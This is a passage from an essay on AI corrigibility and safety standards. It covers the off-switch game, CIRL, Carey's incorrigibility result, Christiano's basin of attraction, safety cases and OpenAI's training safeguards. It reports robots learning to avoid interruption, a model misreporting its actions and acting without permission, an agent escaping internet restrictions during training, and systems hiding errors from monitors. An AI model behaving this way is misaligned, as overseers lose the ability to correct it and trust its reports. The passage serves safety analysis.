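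If the direct route takes ten steps, the robot earns 40 when nobody interrupts it and about −100 when somebody does, for an average of −30. If pressing the button adds five steps, the robot earns 35 every time. Pressing the button would still be better than the direct route if it added almost 70 steps. Avoiding human control is therefore the best policy, even though the reward contains no preference for it.

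Whether a robot learns to avoid interruptions depends partly on its learning algorithm. If people interrupt it by overriding its actions, an algorithm such as Q-learning does not learn to avoid interruptions, because it estimates the value of actions independently of the policy being followed. Leike and colleagues note that Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, lacks this property but that a simple change can sometimes provide it. Indifference to interruptions is useful, but it gives the robot no reason to help anyone find out what is wrong with its reward.

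Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried to supply that reason in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They describe a game in which a person and a robot share one reward, but only the person knows what it is. Both do best when she teaches the robot the reward and it learns from her. A robot that learns that she likes coffee should bring her coffee, not start wanting coffee for itself.

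In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), the same group applied this to shutdown. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know its value to the person, U. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or wait and let her decide. If she allows the action exactly when U is positive, waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0), which is at least as much as either alternative.

Suppose the robot is deciding whether to throw away a box of old papers. It estimates a 60 percent chance that doing so is worth 10 to its owner and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Asking first is worth 6 on average, because she would stop the robot in the bad case. The robot's uncertainty about what she wants therefore gives it a reason to leave her in control.

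The robot's incentive to ask shrinks if the owner makes mistakes, and also as the robot learns what she wants. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth 6 − 10e, and the robot does better acting on its own when e is above 40 percent. A robot that is 99 percent sure she wants the papers gone earns 9.8 on average by acting and 9.9 − 10e by asking, so it will go ahead without her even if her chance of answering wrongly is only 2 percent. This is reasonable if its 99 percent is accurate, but if it isn't, she has lost control just when she needs it.

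*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) shows that programmers can remove the incentive altogether by giving the robot the wrong range of rewards to consider, so that it learns nothing useful from a shutdown command. In the example with the papers, suppose the programmers mistakenly gave the bad case a probability of only one in 1,000, and told the robot that its owner presses the wrong button 5 percent of the time. When she presses the off switch, the robot uses Bayes' rule to calculate about a 2 percent chance that throwing the papers away is bad, and concludes that she probably made a mistake. If the programmers had left out the bad case completely, the robot would not change its mind however many times she repeated the command.

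Carey responded by looking for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works correctly. A designer would then have to get that module right, rather than a whole probability distribution over human wishes. He also described difficulties with simple ways of building such systems. Soares and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, had earlier examined several ways to make an agent accept changes to its goals and found that none met all their requirements.

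Christiano (2017) is more optimistic in a post also called *Corrigibility*. He considers a system that tries to do what its overseer wants in the near term but understands her wishes only roughly. Even a rough understanding should include that she wants to know what the system is doing and be able to fix it. The system would therefore help her find its errors, including errors about what she wants. Each correction would make it easier to correct, so the designers only have to start close enough, within what he calls a "broad basin of attraction".

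Suppose each round of correction multiplies the system's error by k and adds a new error of size c. If the error starts at 20, with k = 0.5 and c = 1, it falls to 11, then 6.5, then 4.25, and approaches 2. In general, when k is below 1, the error approaches c/(1 − k), so new mistakes keep it from reaching zero. With k = 1.1 instead, it rises to 23, then 26.3, and keeps growing. Christiano is in effect claiming that k is below 1 for a wide range of starting errors.

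Errors that affect correction are the most troubling for this claim. A system that is slightly wrong about how its owner likes her floors will probably help her correct the error. One that has learned to seek her approval may hide its mistakes, since hiding them gets her approval, and a training process that rewards apparent honesty could select for this behavior. Christiano's argument offers little help in telling the two systems apart from outside, but it does reduce what the designers have to check, from everything the system values to whether it supports correction.

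Newer models are not always better aligned. OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, it was less honest about which actions it had taken and sometimes went ahead without asking the user's permission. Both faults make a system harder to correct. The case is weak evidence against Christiano, because people made the changes between versions and the model was not trying to correct itself. But it shows that k can exceed 1 for a generation. The developers noticed because they had tests that did not depend on the model's own account.

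### A small risk under checked assumptions

The fourth standard drops the requirement that a system be known to be right. It usually takes the form of a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that it does not pose an unacceptable risk.

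The logic of such an argument is simple. If it rests on several assumptions, then

risk ≤ risk if all the assumptions hold + the sum of the chances that each one fails.

If the risk is 0.1 percent when every assumption holds, and each of five assumptions has a 1 percent chance of being false, the total risk is at most 5.1 percent. To bring that bound below 1 percent, each assumption has to be more than 99.8 percent certain. Unlike the calculations for layered remedies, this bound holds however the failures depend on one another, but it requires the list of assumptions to be complete.

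On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that such arguments can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

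The technical guidelines fall under three headings: alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the first defence as not rewarding hacks during training. Developers would use AI agents and manual review to clean up the training data, and would adjust graders to penalise models that exploit their tests. They would hide the model's step-by-step reasoning from the graders, so that training does not teach the model to evade a monitor that reads it. They would also have models from the training run attack their own sandbox, the closed environment they train in, to find gaps. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use of the model.

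A Chinese report on the guidelines, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, explains how people would review the argument. Someone from another team looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent with an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If a new finding, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the argument, a plan to pause all the affected runs takes effect.

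An argument built on these guidelines relies on several assumptions. Reviewers and graders must be able to recognise a reward hack, which is the original problem again. Monitors trained on known kinds of misbehaviour must catch the kinds that matter, and the model's written reasoning must reveal what it is doing. A sandbox that the current model cannot escape must also contain future models. The three people with vetoes must be able to recognise an unacceptable risk.

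Some of these assumptions have already failed. In September 2026, an agent in training got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, and OpenAI paused training on its most capable models. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026), the company has introduced safety cases and trains frontier models with no live internet access. During training, it relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment. It relies more on alignment once a model is in wider use, so the argument for deployment depends most on the model being aligned, an assumption the argument for training tries to avoid.

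Thezvi objects that nobody can list everything that might go wrong. He considers the guidelines a good list and a large improvement on current practice, but does not think following them all would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. A danger that nobody has thought of adds nothing to the risk calculated with the formula, but may make up most of the actual risk. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave it up for strategic reasons. That would help with the checking, since attempts are more common than disasters and give earlier warning that an assumption is wrong.

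A defender can reply that a safety case at least makes its assumptions visible, so that outsiders can test them. OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on November 16. As thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports, one of them, Apollo Research, will spend four months testing four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert safeguards.
- Strong evaluations do not bring out subversion.
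- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

The second and third claims depend heavily on the fourth, so assessors would do well to start with the fourth. If a model can plan subversion without leaving a trace, finding no subversion in tests or daily use shows very little.

The assessors also work within limits. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Thezvi argues that this arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. The safety of the system then depends partly on how much the assessors can see.

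### Does the chain of standards ever end?

If every standard needs another to support it, the result is a regress. But a regress can stop in at least three ways, so it doesn't follow that nobody can be justified in trusting any standard.

The chain of specifications can end in something people can check. A computer can check each step of a proof, and a homeowner can look under the rug for dirt. Either check can fail, but a mistake would be small and easy to find, and people with no shared history can repeat the check. Carey's verified module and Everitt and colleagues' single reliable place are attempts to make what has to be trusted small enough to check.

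It can end in human judgement accepted as final. If the homeowner says she wants a clean floor, no further fact about her floor could show that she is wrong to want it. This holds only for what she wants. The supervisor with the two switches was the right person to decide that the safe state was the goal, but she was wrong about how to reach it. Treating her as the final authority on both would have sent the robot to the unsafe state.

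It can also end in a process that shrinks its own errors. Nobody has to be right at the start, but the process must start close enough and k must stay below 1. Someone outside the process also has to measure whether the errors are shrinking, because a system that is getting better at hiding its errors would otherwise look like one that is improving.

| Standard | What has to be right | Where the chain ends |
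|---|---|---|
| True reward in full | The ranking of every outcome that optimisation might reach | Human judgement |
| Formal proof | The world model and the specification | A checkable proof, with human judgement about what to specify |
| Help with correction | A system that starts out open to correction, and people who notice its errors | A process that shrinks its errors |
| Small risk under assumptions | Each assumption, and the completeness of the list | Tests of the assumptions, with human judgement about acceptable risk |

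The regress is vicious when each new standard is as hard to check as the one before. It isn't vicious for the cleaning robot, because looking under a rug is far simpler than writing a reward. But when a medical treatment's effects take decades to appear, people judge the treatment by the doctor's opinion and the doctor by a panel's opinion, and neither step brings them closer to something they can observe. The same problem arises when a plan is too complicated for anyone to follow and the only available check is another system's equally complicated evaluation.

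All three endings also need people who can understand what they are checking, judging or correcting. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a later proposal in which Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. They suggest limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, which society could raise as confidence in safety techniques grows. Companies would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each threshold. For the first threshold, they would focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

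This would keep systems in the range where the chain can still end, but it depends on measuring capability correctly. OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, combined with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture the gains models make by reasoning step by step. The figures OpenAI has published come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.
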